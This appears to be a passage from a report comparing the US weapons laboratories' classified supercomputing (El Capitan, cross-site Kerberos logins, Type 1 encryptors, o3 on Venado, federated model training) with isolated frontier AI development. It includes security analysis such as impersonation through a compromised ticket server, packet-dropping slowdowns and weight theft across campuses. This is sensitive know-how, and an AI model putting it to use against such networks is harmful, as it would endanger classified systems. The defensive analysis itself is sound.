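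LLNL tries to keep programs working without changes throughout a major version of TOSS, but doesn't promise this between major versions. Users moving from El Capitan, which began on TOSS 4, to Lynx may need to recompile their programs. LLNL also has to patch and test both versions for as long as it uses them. Red Hat plans to end regular support for the Linux version that TOSS 4 is based on in 2029, so El Capitan will probably need a major upgrade if it lasts as long as Sierra did.

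A major upgrade interrupts users more than a monthly patch does. LLNL (2023) scheduled three to five days in July 2023 to move each of several clusters to TOSS 4. Support for TOSS 3 ended 11 months later, so Livermore had time to deal with problems.

Licensing can be as disruptive as new hardware. Anaconda is a popular collection of Python packages for data science and AI. Its publisher began charging larger organizations in 2020 and extended its paid terms to AI agents in 2024. The free tool for installing packages, conda, uses the paid collection by default, so users who keep the default settings add to the laboratory's license use. LLNL considers the license prohibitively expensive and will let it expire in 2027. The laboratory will begin blocking Anaconda's paid channels in February.

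A classified machine can't contact Anaconda's servers, but Livermore would presumably still need a license for new copies of Anaconda's software that it brought inside. Staff therefore need replacements on both sides of the air gap. Livermore recommends several, including conda-forge, a free collection run by volunteers. Argonne's experience suggests that AI users can manage without the paid packages. ALCF's *New conda module available on Polaris* describes a set of software for Argonne's Polaris machine that uses nothing from Anaconda's default channel. The set includes PyTorch and Megatron-core, a library for training large language models.

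Even a free source can change in ways that a local mirror doesn't detect. Anaconda announced that after 7 August 2026, Nvidia's own channel would stop receiving updates to some of its CUDA packages, which AI programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. New versions would still be published on conda-forge and Anaconda's main channel. The old packages remain available, so a mirror that copies only Nvidia's channel would keep working without an error but get no more fixes for those packages. Someone has to read these announcements and update the mirror's settings.

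Livermore's staff and users also handle bugs together. In October 2025, Gonsiorowski asked users to help repair files that a fault in the Lustre file system had left with mismatched sizes. Livermore gave them lists of the affected files and a repair program. Its advice included checking what the program would do before letting it replace anything.

### Dividing up El Capitan's time

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia share El Capitan through the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign (ATCC). Projects propose work for a six-month round. The program's leaders agreed on a new process for these rounds, which LeGendre and Bertsch say is meant to reduce paperwork for regular users. The laboratories have not published each one's share of the machine.

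El Capitan has 11,136 nodes, so a 182-day round contains about 48.6 million node-hours. Training a model the size of GPT-4, at 40% utilization, would use about 3.5 million node-hours, or 7% of the round, which is a plausible share for one large project. Training Grok 4 would take nearly two rounds, which the weapons program could hardly spare.

Six-month rounds suit weapons work because some of the main deadlines, such as the annual assessment, are predictable. An AI developer may choose each day's experiments based on the previous day's results. It could still use rounds to divide the machine between teams, but each team should be able to change its jobs daily. The developer should also leave some capacity unassigned for following up on unexpected, promising results.

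### Repairing nodes and getting help

When Flux detects a hardware fault, administrators can drain the affected node so that the scheduler sends it no new jobs. If the node still works, its current job may finish first. A technician then finds the faulty part and replaces it from local stock, and the node must pass its tests before Flux uses it again. Without draining, a broken node can crash one job after another because it keeps appearing to be free.

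Returning a faulty part to the manufacturer is harder. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, but a drive keeps them, so a failed drive from a classified machine has to stay at the laboratory until staff destroy it. A circuit board may also contain small chips that retain data. Some manufacturers let customers keep failed drives for an extra fee. An isolated AI site should include this option in its purchase contract and ask for a list of every component that can store data without power.

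Repairs would take few people, even at a very large site. At the interruption rate Meta reported, a job on 440,000 chips would stop about 200 times a day. If a third of those stops each needed an hour of a technician's time, nine technicians could do the work in eight-hour shifts, or 18 people if each technician needed an escort. This estimate leaves out difficult faults and time walking around the site. Still, it suggests finding enough spare parts might be harder than staffing the repairs.

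Livermore's users can call a hotline for help, but only from 8 a.m. to noon and 1 to 4:45 p.m. on weekdays, except holidays, according to Gonsiorowski's slides. They can also visit an office in Building 453, in an area that requires a Q clearance. Staff answer questions in an online chat channel, which users from the other two laboratories need an invitation to join. People with El Capitan accounts can read detailed documentation.

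These hours would be far too short for a commercial training run. A fault that needed a specialist at 4:45 p.m. on Friday might go unrepaired for 63 hours. The estimated cost of Colossus 2, spread over five years, is about $26 million a day, so leaving the whole site idle for that long would waste about $68 million. A developer at that scale would save money by keeping specialists on site around the clock.

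### Adapting an AI developer's habits

| Habit | Arrangement inside the air gap | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily changes to the developer's own code | Code storage and automatic tests on the isolated network | Little |
| Thousands of public packages | Local mirrors with regular imports | Hours to weeks for a new package |
| Remote help from chip and network suppliers | Suppliers' engineers on site, or an unclassified example of the fault | Days or longer for difficult faults |
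| AI coding agents | A model on the isolated network, with local packages and documentation | Little once it works, but large setup costs |

Researchers who write their code on the isolated network can change it as often as they like without moving files across the boundary. Team members outside can send in just the latest changes, but results take longer to come out because someone has to review them. The developer should therefore put researchers who work on the same code on the same side of the air gap where possible.

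Public packages are easy to copy but harder to keep up to date. AI researchers often want a library released that week, sometimes because it fixes a problem they have. Importing packages daily would satisfy most of them, but some delay improves security. Malicious versions sometimes stay online for hours or days before anyone notices, so a developer that normally waited a week before importing new versions would avoid many of them. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route.

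Isolation would disrupt remote support most. On a connected cluster, a supplier's engineer can log in, examine a faulty network card and try a fix within an hour. On an isolated one, the engineer has to travel to the site or work from a description of the fault and an example that reproduces it. The problem is worse with new hardware, because only a few people at the manufacturer may understand it. A developer should have some of those people on site from the first day and ask them to train its staff.

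AI coding agents normally send a programmer's code to a model in an outside data center, which an air gap prevents. An agent on the isolated network would need a model running there and a mirror of the packages it might try to install. The developer should also make sure that software licenses cover the agent's use. Some agents can install packages and run programs without asking anyone, and the mirror would limit what public software they could obtain.

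Livermore's software rules would add few restrictions on such an agent. Lee writes that the TOSS guide dropped Red Hat's requirement for a list of approved programs because people use TOSS to develop software. That exception is reasonable for human programmers, who need to run the new programs they write. An AI agent with the same account could also write and run a program that nobody had reviewed, so it would need tighter limits than a human user.

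## Linking the three laboratories and admitting remote users

El Capitan is in California, but many of its users work more than 800 miles away in New Mexico. They reach it over encrypted lines that join the classified networks of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Although the machine has no path to the internet, its security depends on the security of every site that can connect to it.

### Why one machine serves three laboratories

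The weapons program has never been able to afford a leading machine for each laboratory. Daukantas (2000), in *Energy works on high-end supercomputer WANs*, reported that the program planned one machine at each of the next three steps in speed, none of them at Sandia. Dona Crawford, a Sandia director, said this was why her laboratory wanted fast long-distance links.

One machine can serve many users. LLNL estimates that El Capitan can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution. A network link costs far less than a second El Capitan for Sandia, which would cost about $600 million plus a building. LLNL staff can also log in to Crossroads at Los Alamos, so each laboratory has access to more than one computer design.

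### The classified network since 2000

The ASC program built its own classified long-distance network, DisCom (short for Distance Computing). *Network Protocol Changes Can Improve DisCom WAN Performance* (Hu and Tolendino, 2005) describes links of 2.5 gigabits a second. The program had originally hoped for 100 gigabits a second by 2004. The paper's diagram shows four sites rather than three because Sandia also has a campus in Livermore. The sites are connected through encryptors and commercial carriers.

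Users didn't fill even the slower links. In the busiest hour of August 2004, 210 GB crossed between Livermore and Sandia in New Mexico, about a quarter of what the line could carry. The program had expected very large files, but a simulation typically wrote a separate file for each node, and many users sent them one by one. Most files in a sample from May 2003 were around 50 MB, while the transfer software needed files of 1 GB or more to reach full speed.

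Distance also caused trouble. The standard internet protocol, TCP, responds to a lost packet by halving the amount of data it has in transit. It then adds back roughly one packet per round trip. For a single stream at 10 gigabits a second, with 9,000-byte packets and a round trip of 30 milliseconds, the recovery works out as follows:

- 10¹⁰ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁸ bits in transit at full speed, or about 4,170 packets
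- 4,170 ÷ 2 = 2,085 packets to regain after a loss
- 2,085 × 0.03 = about 63 seconds to return to full speed

The laboratories reduced the problem by splitting transfers into parallel streams, so that one lost packet slowed only part of the traffic. Sandia also tested versions of TCP that recover faster.

Sandia's *Modeling the 10-gigabit ethernet ASC WAN* (2006) describes a rebuilt network with 10-gigabit links in a ring of three nodes. A ring can usually keep working if one line is cut, because traffic can go around the other way. LLNL still uses the name DisCom in its guide to moving files between the laboratories, but the guide gives no speed, and the present links may be much faster.

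NNSA has a broader classified network, the Enterprise Secure Network (ESN), for the whole weapons complex, including the factories. The network was based in Nevada when NNSA unveiled it in April 2008 (NNSA 2008). More recently, NNSA launched the ESN Hub, a central classified computing environment meant to shorten design work that involves several sites. Livermore is the Hub's primary data center.

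The Hub changes where people's work is stored. The agenda for NLIT (2025), a conference for the laboratories' IT staff, lists a classified session on the Hub's virtual desktops, which run on a central server and send the user a picture of the screen. A recent LLNL job notice seeks someone to help move older ESN functions into the central environment, so the change is unfinished. NNSA also chose Sandia to build a separate Secret Cloud Network for email and collaboration, according to Sandia News' *Information & Security Engineering*.

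The only comparable speed for later years is that of DOE's unclassified science network, which completed a prototype 100-gigabit link across the country in 2011, according to Route Fifty's *DOE completes first cross-country 100-gigabit network* (2011).

| Date | Network | Published speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | DisCom, between the three laboratories | 2.5 gigabits a second |
| 2006 | DisCom, rebuilt as a ring | 10 gigabits a second |
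| 2008 | ESN, for all NNSA sites | None |
| 2011 | DOE's unclassified science network | 100 gigabits a second |
| By 2025 | ESN Hub | None |

### A Los Alamos user's session on El Capitan

The login instructions from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are public. For a weapons designer at Los Alamos who already has a Q clearance, a session goes roughly like this:

1. The designer requests a Livermore account through SARAPE, a website that opens only from the networks of approved sites.
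2. Once Livermore has created the account, the designer sits down at a classified workstation in a secure area at Los Alamos and logs in to a classified machine named redcap.
3. The command `kinit -f` asks for a one-time code from a Los Alamos security card. In return, a server at Los Alamos issues a Kerberos ticket, a small encrypted file that proves the user's identity for a limited time.
4. The designer connects to El Capitan with `ssh`, a program that opens an encrypted command line on another computer. The connection leaves Los Alamos through an encryptor, crosses a carrier's line and enters Livermore's classified network through a matching encryptor.
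5. El Capitan accepts the ticket without asking for a password and puts the designer on a login node, where people edit files and submit jobs.
6. When a job finishes, the designer can study the results at Livermore or copy them to Los Alamos with a file-transfer tool.

A Sandia user follows the same steps from a classified machine at Sandia. People at Livermore without a classified connection in their offices can use shared workstations in Building 453, according to LLNL's *Access Prerequisites*.

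This arrangement spares users a separate password for each laboratory, but it makes Livermore rely on Los Alamos to verify the identity of Los Alamos users. An intruder who took over the ticket server at Los Alamos could pose as any Los Alamos user with a Livermore account. The `-f` option adds a smaller risk because it forwards the user's ticket to the next machine, where an intruder with administrator privileges could use it until it expired.

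The trust is mutual. LLNL tells its users that they can reach Crossroads from Livermore's classified network without a password, and Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL Internal Webpages* describes a similar route from Los Alamos to Sandia. On the unclassified side, LLNL began accepting Los Alamos logins in its Restricted Zone in March 2023, but Sandia users still need a Livermore token there. They don't need one for the classified machines, perhaps because everyone on that network has already passed stricter checks.

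### Replacing the RSA tokens

Livermore's own staff log in to classified machines with a PIN and a code from an RSA token, a small device that displays a new number every minute or so. By March 2026, Livermore also accepted credentials that NNSA issues for the ESN Hub, but only on classified websites such as GitLab, where programmers store code. Command-line logins still required the token. New users who already had an ESN Hub credential no longer had to wait for a token in the mail. Gonsiorowski told users that month that the tokens would eventually be retired, but gave no date.

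The new credential probably grew out of a service described in *Enterprise Credentialing Service Statement of Work (SOW)* (Lee and Ecklund, 2020), which was planned for about 17,000 users at 15 sites. The document doesn't name ESN, but it describes smartcards for a closed NNSA network, with the main servers at Livermore and a second set in Las Vegas.

Each card holds a secret key. At login, the server sends a random number, the card signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against a certificate from NNSA's central authority. The key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper cannot capture anything reusable for a later login.

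A common credential leaves fewer login systems to protect, but a failure in it would affect more sites. Lee and Ecklund wanted tamper-resistant hardware in the data centers to generate every user's key and then load it onto a card. An intruder who copied keys at that stage could impersonate people across the complex. An AI developer with several campuses would face the same tradeoff and should at least keep its top-level signing key on a machine with no network connection, as the NNSA plan required.

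### What an encryptor protects

The NSA approves the encryptors that protect classified data on public lines, and weapons data generally needs the grade called Type 1. An encryptor is a box between a site's classified router and the carrier's line. It scrambles outgoing data with a secret key, and a box with the right key at the other end restores it. A modern encryptor also rejects data that someone has altered in transit.

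Crawford described two encryption designs. The traditional one encrypts everything, including the addresses, on a line between two fixed points. She said it could not scale to the network the program was planning. The other, end-to-end encryption, encrypts only the contents and leaves the addresses readable, so a shared network can route the messages. Sandia's *Scalable end-to-end encryption technology for supra-gigabit/second networking* points out that this protects the contents even if the equipment in between is untrusted.

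When Sandia started on the problem, no encryptor was fast enough. Its engineers designed a chip that ran at 6.7 gigabits a second, about ten times as fast as any other known encryptor, according to *Sandia researchers develop world's fastest encryptor* in Sandia LabNews. The chip influenced a product that GTE was building for classified DOE and military networks. Speed is less of an obstacle now. The NRO, which runs US spy satellites, has specified an encryptor for classified data on commercial lines at up to 100 gigabits a second.

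The NRO specification also calls for traffic-flow security that the operator can select. This hides the pattern of use, typically by filling quiet periods with meaningless data.

| An attacker on the carrier's line tries to | Whole line encrypted, always full | Only contents encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Fails, unless the keys or the encryption are weak | Fails, with the same exception |
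| Learn which sites are communicating | Learns only where the line goes | Sees the addresses |
| Learn when and how much they send | Sees a constant stream | Sees every burst |
| Cut or slow the line | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Store the traffic to decrypt later | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An attacker who dropped a few packets could slow a line without cutting it. Under a standard formula, the speed of one ordinary TCP stream is about 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate). With the packet size and round trip used earlier, losing one packet in 10,000 would limit a stream to about 290 megabits a second, or 3% of a 10-gigabit line. Staff could easily mistake the loss for a faulty cable.

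The pattern of traffic could reveal more about AI training than about weapons simulation. If two campuses exchanged corrections at every training step, an observer could see when a run started and stopped, and could estimate the model's size from the size of each burst. A developer should therefore send a constant stream of filler data to hide this pattern. Encryptors do not help if an attacker already controls a computer at one of the sites, because they will encrypt and deliver the attacker's messages like any others.

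### The cloud environment with Amazon

NNSA has extended shared computing through a cloud environment it set up with Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced that this was the first cloud to receive an enterprise authorization for Secret Restricted Data, which approves its use across the weapons complex. Laboratories and factories can use common tools there for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

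The environment will also host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, a national program the president launched in November 2025 to use AI in science.

NNSA has not published who operates the environment day to day, where its computers are, how large they are, what they cost, or how the environment connects to machines like El Capitan. An Amazon vice president referred to the company's "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure", which suggests that Amazon supplied the hardware but does not show whether its staff can reach the running system. For a developer that wants to rent isolated computers, staff access is probably the most important of these unknowns, because an administrator at the cloud company could be as dangerous as one of the developer's own.

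MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for government customers, with a goal of 1.3 GW of capacity, about 37 times El Capitan's peak power draw. The total includes ordinary government cloud regions as well as Secret and Top Secret ones, so only part would be isolated. This is still only a plan, but AWS already builds AI sites of around 1 GW.

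### Livermore's new communications building

In June 2026 Livermore completed the Digital Infrastructure Capability Expansion (DICE), a 13,000-square-foot building that will be its main entry point for networking and communications. The laboratory says it is three times the size of the 1985 building it replaces. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, called the old arrangement one of the most significant risks facing the site.

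DICE will serve more than 600 buildings. Duplicate power, cooling and network paths should let staff repair one while another stays in use. When the building opened, Livermore still had to move its systems in, which it expected to take months. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2024) shows $67.3 million for the project in the 2023 fiscal year, though this may not be its total cost. Livermore mentions secure communications but does not say which classified links will pass through the building.

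An isolated AI campus would need a similar building. Lines that all enter at one place are easier to guard and monitor, but a fire there could cut off the campus. A second entry building on the far side of the site would cost little compared with the computers.

### More sites and more people to trust

Sharing a machine keeps it busier, since one laboratory can use it when another has less work to run. But each new site adds workstations, administrators and login servers that an attacker could exploit. Someone trying to reach El Capitan, at Livermore, could start at whichever connected site has the weakest security.

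If each site independently had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 6% with three sites and 26% with 15. The 2% is invented, and a breach at one site would not automatically open the others. Most of the 17,000 people in the smartcard plan presumably have no account on El Capitan, and those who do can read only the files their work requires. Even so, nearly every added site increases the total risk.

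Sandia National Laboratories lists the weapons factories, NNSA's headquarters and six universities among the places that can request accounts through SARAPE. The universities presumably use it for unclassified machines, but one system still handles requests from very different groups, and a mistake in it could give someone the wrong kind of account.

Virtual desktops limit the risk from remote users because the files stay in the data center. An AI developer could also cap the speed of each remote session. At 1 megabit per second, someone would need 185 days of continuous transfer to copy out 2 TB of model weights. The weapons laboratories can't easily set such a cap, because their users need to move large simulation results between sites.

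### Training one model on several campuses

AI developers have a different reason to link sites. A single site may not have enough electricity for the largest training runs, so a developer may want to train one model across several campuses. The laboratories have jointly trained one AI model, but their other published uses of the classified links are mainly logins and file transfers, which need far less bandwidth than training across sites.

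If three campuses, each with the computing power of El Capitan, trained the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier estimate, each would hold a copy of the model and take about 2.7 seconds to process its 16 million tokens per step. The campuses would then have to combine their corrections, which come to 1 TB. With the usual method for a ring of three, each campus would send four-thirds of that amount, or about 1.07 × 10¹³ bits.

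| Speed of each link | Time to combine the corrections | Compared with the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 gigabits a second (DisCom, 2005) | 71 minutes | About 1,560 times as long |
| 10 gigabits a second (DisCom, 2006) | 18 minutes | About 390 times as long |
| 100 gigabits a second (DOE's open network, 2011) | 107 seconds | About 39 times as long |
| 4,000 gigabits a second | 2.7 seconds | Equal |

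Training in lockstep would therefore need links about 400 times as fast as the latest published speed for the laboratories' network. Distance is a minor problem, since signal travel would add less than a tenth of a second per step. The lines are feasible because a pair of optical fibres can carry dozens of 100-gigabit signals at different wavelengths. With 100-gigabit encryptors, the developer would need about 40 at each end of each of the three links, or 240 in all, and staff to manage their keys. The encryptors would be a substantial expense, but a small one compared with the chips. Campuses with ten times El Capitan's power would need up to ten times the bandwidth, although larger training steps would offset some of that increase.

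The campuses could also communicate less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone for about 500 steps before combining the results. In this example, 500 steps take 23 minutes and the exchange takes 18 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, so even the 2006 network could keep up if training continued during the exchange. However, the researchers first tested DiLoCo on models with at most 400 million weights, so a developer would have to check that it doesn't degrade a model more than a thousand times larger.

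Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across campuses. One campus can update the weights and send copies to the others, which run the model's attempts at each task and return mostly text. Sending 1 TB of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

All these methods put a complete copy of the weights on every campus, so a thief needs to break into only one. A developer could instead give each campus a third of the model's layers, so that no site holds the whole model, but every token's intermediate results would then have to cross between campuses. If the results for each token are 16,384 two-byte numbers, the links would have to carry about 4,600 gigabits a second in each direction, and the campuses could no longer communicate only every 500 steps. Unless a shortage of electricity forces the developer to split training between sites, it would be safer to keep the weights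 at one site and connect the others by slow, monitored terminals.

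## Running AI models on the classified side

Scientists at all three weapons laboratories can now use OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere before delivering it, and using the model does not change its weights. Adapting a model changes its weights by training it further on new data. Training a model from scratch, as an isolated AI developer would have to do, takes far more computing power. The laboratories have not announced a large language model trained from scratch on a classified network.

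### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement in January 2025. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a later reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Los Alamos planned to share the machine running the model with Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

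OpenAI delivered the weights of o3 in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Carrying the drives let OpenAI keep custody of the weights until they reached the laboratory. It probably did not choose this method for speed, since a fast link can transfer a file of that kind in under an hour.

The order of events after that is unclear. Vox reports that scientists used the model for general research until August, when Venado moved to a secure network. But LANL was already describing the move in early May. If Vox is right, weights that arrived under armed guard spent up to three months on a less protected network, although Vox also says the laboratory's computers are cut off from the internet.

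The planned uses include studies of plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). Users type questions at their desks, much as they would with the public ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". This is good evidence of demand, but the laboratory has not published measurements of how much the model improves weapons work. Moving Venado to the classified side also cut off several unclassified research projects that were using it.

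Neither OpenAI nor the laboratories said in their announcements who controls the copy of the weights. Los Alamos has physical custody. The machine has no connection to OpenAI's offices, so the company presumably can't monitor queries or switch the model off remotely. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from researchers with clearances. That gives the company some influence, but it is unclear whether its reviewers can veto a use.

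OpenAI probably can't take its copy back either, since a drive that has been in a classified computer becomes classified. It would have to ask the laboratory to erase the weights and trust that it did. A developer that puts a model on a government machine should agree beforehand on who may copy or adapt the weights, who keeps the usage logs, and how the arrangement ends.

Venado is also small by the standards of AI training. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, according to LANL, each with a graphics processor comparable to an Nvidia H100. Their combined BF16 peak is about 2.5 exaFLOP/s, or 6% of El Capitan's. At 40% utilization, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take Venado more than seven months, so it is much better suited to running models that are already trained.

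### Agreements with other developers

The Pentagon, which runs its own classified networks, has gone further than DOE in signing up AI companies. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists agreements announced on 1 May with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Some of these companies already worked on classified networks, so it was unclear how much the agreements changed.

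Anthropic was not on the list. It had asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. The dispute matters for isolated sites because once a customer has the weights on a closed network, the developer can't enforce its conditions technically and has to rely on the contract and on the customer's need for newer models.

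The customer also has a problem if its relationship with the supplier fails. OpenAI announced in March that its models would effectively replace Anthropic's in classified settings. Six months later the change was still under way, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on a single company. An isolated site can make such a change easier by keeping its documents, tools and test questions in forms that work with any supplier's model.

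### Models on the laboratories' own networks

Livermore and Sandia also run language models for staff. The agenda for Gonsiorowski's October 2025 user meeting included LLamaMe, apparently an interface that lets programs send requests to Meta's Llama models, and a version of it that adds retrieval. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question.

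Livermore had two small clusters suited to running AI models, Matrix and RZVector, with a total of 176 H100s. Their names and user groups suggest that both are on unclassified networks. Weapons programmers already have the basic software for running AI models on El Capitan, including Livermore's tuned versions of PyTorch, but the laboratory has not described a classified chatbot of its own. Sandia staff have had SandiaAI Chat since May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) describes it as a service for sensitive but unclassified questions, and the first of its kind in the weapons complex.

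### The three laboratories' federated model

Besides using finished models, the laboratories have adapted one together. They named the prototype Chandler, after an Arizona city they treat as a symbolic midpoint between them, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Sandia led the project and the ASC program paid for it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the long-term aim is to build models for nuclear weapons work that shorten modernization programs, which now take more than a decade.

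Each laboratory has documents that commercial models have never seen and that it can't easily hand to the others. Federated learning trains one model while the data stays where it is:

1. The laboratories choose a starting model and convert their data to a common format.
2. A server sends each laboratory the same weights.
3. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data for an agreed number of steps.
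4. It sends the new weights back to the server and keeps the data.
5. The server averages the copies, weight by weight, and sends out the result for the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and the three laboratories return 0.56, 0.51 and 0.49. The plain average is 0.52. If the first laboratory had twice as much data as each of the others, the server could count its value twice and get 0.53. The choice of average matters for Chandler because the laboratories' datasets differ in size.

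*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The team started with Llama 3 models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion. Its main test used about 2 billion tokens from public scientific papers posted since January 2024, after the Llama models' training data ended. The team split the papers among the three laboratories to compare federated training with ordinary training on the whole set. A separate dataset holds the laboratories' own material, including about 150 million tokens in Sandia's first contribution.

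| Model size | Chips | All papers, trained together | Sandia's third alone | Federated, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 4 MI300A | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 4 H100 | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 64 MI300A | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished in August 2026 |

Ideally, three sites working in parallel would take a third as long as one, or 15 hours for the middle model. Federated training took 28 hours, partly because that figure can include time jobs spent waiting in a queue. Moving the weights need not take long. By Carlson's figure, a copy of the largest model is about 130 GB, so each laboratory would transfer 2.1 TB to send and receive it eight times, which would take 28 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

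Software caused more trouble than bandwidth. The federated programs ran on login nodes, which have limited memory and many other users, until Nvidia and others reduced the programs' memory use. The programs also had to stay in constant contact, although they did useful work only a small percentage of the time, and a run could fail if they lost synchronization. Torchtitan, the public program that did the training at each site, changed so quickly that the team struggled to keep a working version. On a classified network, each of these fixes would have had to come in through the one-way link.

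The tests also better indicate what El Capitan's processors can do. On 64 MI300A chips, the largest model trained at about 638 tokens a second per chip. At six operations per weight per token, that is 27% of the chip's BF16 peak, below the 40% a well-prepared commercial team might reach. More tuning could raise that percentage.

The data in these runs was almost certainly unclassified. Carlson calls the laboratories' own material proprietary, and the timed runs used two Sandia machines and RZAdams, which is on one of Livermore's unclassified networks. Si Hammond of the ASC program office told Sandia Lab News that NNSA "is going to need" a lasting ability to train models on classified datasets, which suggests that it did not yet have one.

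Carlson reports training times but no test scores, so it is hard to tell whether the federated model answers as well as one trained on all the papers together. The team got better results when it added reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the answers, but training then took much more computing.

### Plans to train on classified data

DOE's largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which Vox describes as a $320 million initiative to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. That budget is less than 1% of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. NNSA has not announced a large training run in the Amazon cloud environment that will host its first work for the mission.

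For the Genesis Mission, Carlson's team is reusing its federated method to train models of partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat and pressure change across space and time. These models learn from examples and then predict new solutions much faster than a full simulation can. The laboratories could eventually train one on the results of weapons simulations, which are already on their classified networks.

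OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a memorandum with DOE that covers information sharing and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Its example was fusion energy, and it did not name any classified project. Congress has given DOE $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, according to CSIS. The most ambitious classified plan is still to train large models on Mission.

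In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Pentagon officials were discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data center would hold the data and a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test whether the extra training helped.

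By September, officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, according to Vincent. This doesn't show that the classified training has begun, because a company can tune a model for military use on unclassified manuals and exercises. In any case, the plan is to adapt existing models, so the companies would still do most of the training at their ordinary data centers.

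### Whether this shows that isolated frontier AI is practical

There is a reasonable case that classified supercomputing is a precedent for isolated AI training. OpenAI handed over the weights of a leading model, and Los Alamos got it working on a machine that the laboratory had not built for that model alone. Scientists at three sites can use it, and demand was high from the start. The federated project then trained models on chips from two manufacturers and combined the results across laboratories, mostly with public software. Few of the remaining obstacles look like problems of basic science.

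These projects leave out most of what a frontier developer does. Training the 70-billion-weight model on two passes through 2 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which El Capitan could complete in under two minutes at 40% utilization. Training GPT-4 took roughly 12,000 times as much computation. Meta had already trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, about 7,500 times as many as the laboratories added. Los Alamos has also worked on its own scientific models, including one of how materials fracture (the laboratory compares the planned system to "a ChatGPT for science"), but it did this while Venado was still on an open network.

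| Task | Main example | Done on a classified network? | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a finished model | o3 on Venado | Yes | Frequent upgrades and agents with wide access |
| Adapting a model | Chandler | None announced | Training on data with different access rules |
| Training from the start | Planned for Mission | None announced for a large language model | Long runs, constant experiments and trillions of imported tokens |

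The model weights on Venado also moved in the easier direction, into a classified system rather than out of one. OpenAI had trained them on its own connected systems, so isolation at Los Alamos could not have protected them during training. It protects the laboratory's questions and documents, and one copy of a model that OpenAI was already offering to customers elsewhere. A developer that wants to keep an unreleased model from being stolen needs isolation months earlier, during training.

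CSIS adds that AI training systems and the areas where staff prepare data are often less protected than the classified networks they support. The federated project fits this pattern, since the team developed its methods on unclassified machines. That is sensible for a prototype, but a developer who did the same with private training methods would expose them.

The replies to the optimistic case show that Venado is weak evidence for isolated training, not that such training is impossible. Successfully training a model with 500 billion weights from scratch on Mission would be much stronger evidence, because Los Alamos would have to keep one job going for weeks and repair it without outside help.

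### Secrets inside a trained model

An air gap keeps secrets from outsiders, but a model trained on classified documents could reveal their contents to people inside who have no need to know. File permissions can't prevent this, because training blends all the documents into one set of weights, and anyone who can question the model might learn something from any document.

Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model trained on military secrets might, for example, reveal an intelligence agent's name to users without the right clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. The model might do so by accident while answering an ordinary question about a region or an operation.

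The federated model could memorize a lot of such material. Morris and colleagues measured a limit of 3.6 bits per weight in much smaller models. At that limit, 70 billion weights could hold about 31 GB, while Sandia's 150 million tokens take up only 0.6 GB at four bytes each. Llama's earlier training must already have used much of that capacity, but the laboratories still can't assume that the weights they exchange are free of each other's documents. Sandia Lab News lists preventing memorization as a subject for further research.

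Retrieval avoids much of the problem, because the software can search only the documents the user may read, and the weights stay the same. When someone changes jobs, an administrator can withdraw access at once, but reliably removing a document from a trained model would mean retraining it. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, makes this argument in The News' *Can AI protect classified data?*. He sells related software, but the argument is sound as long as the permissions are correct and the model does not carry passages from one user's session into another's.

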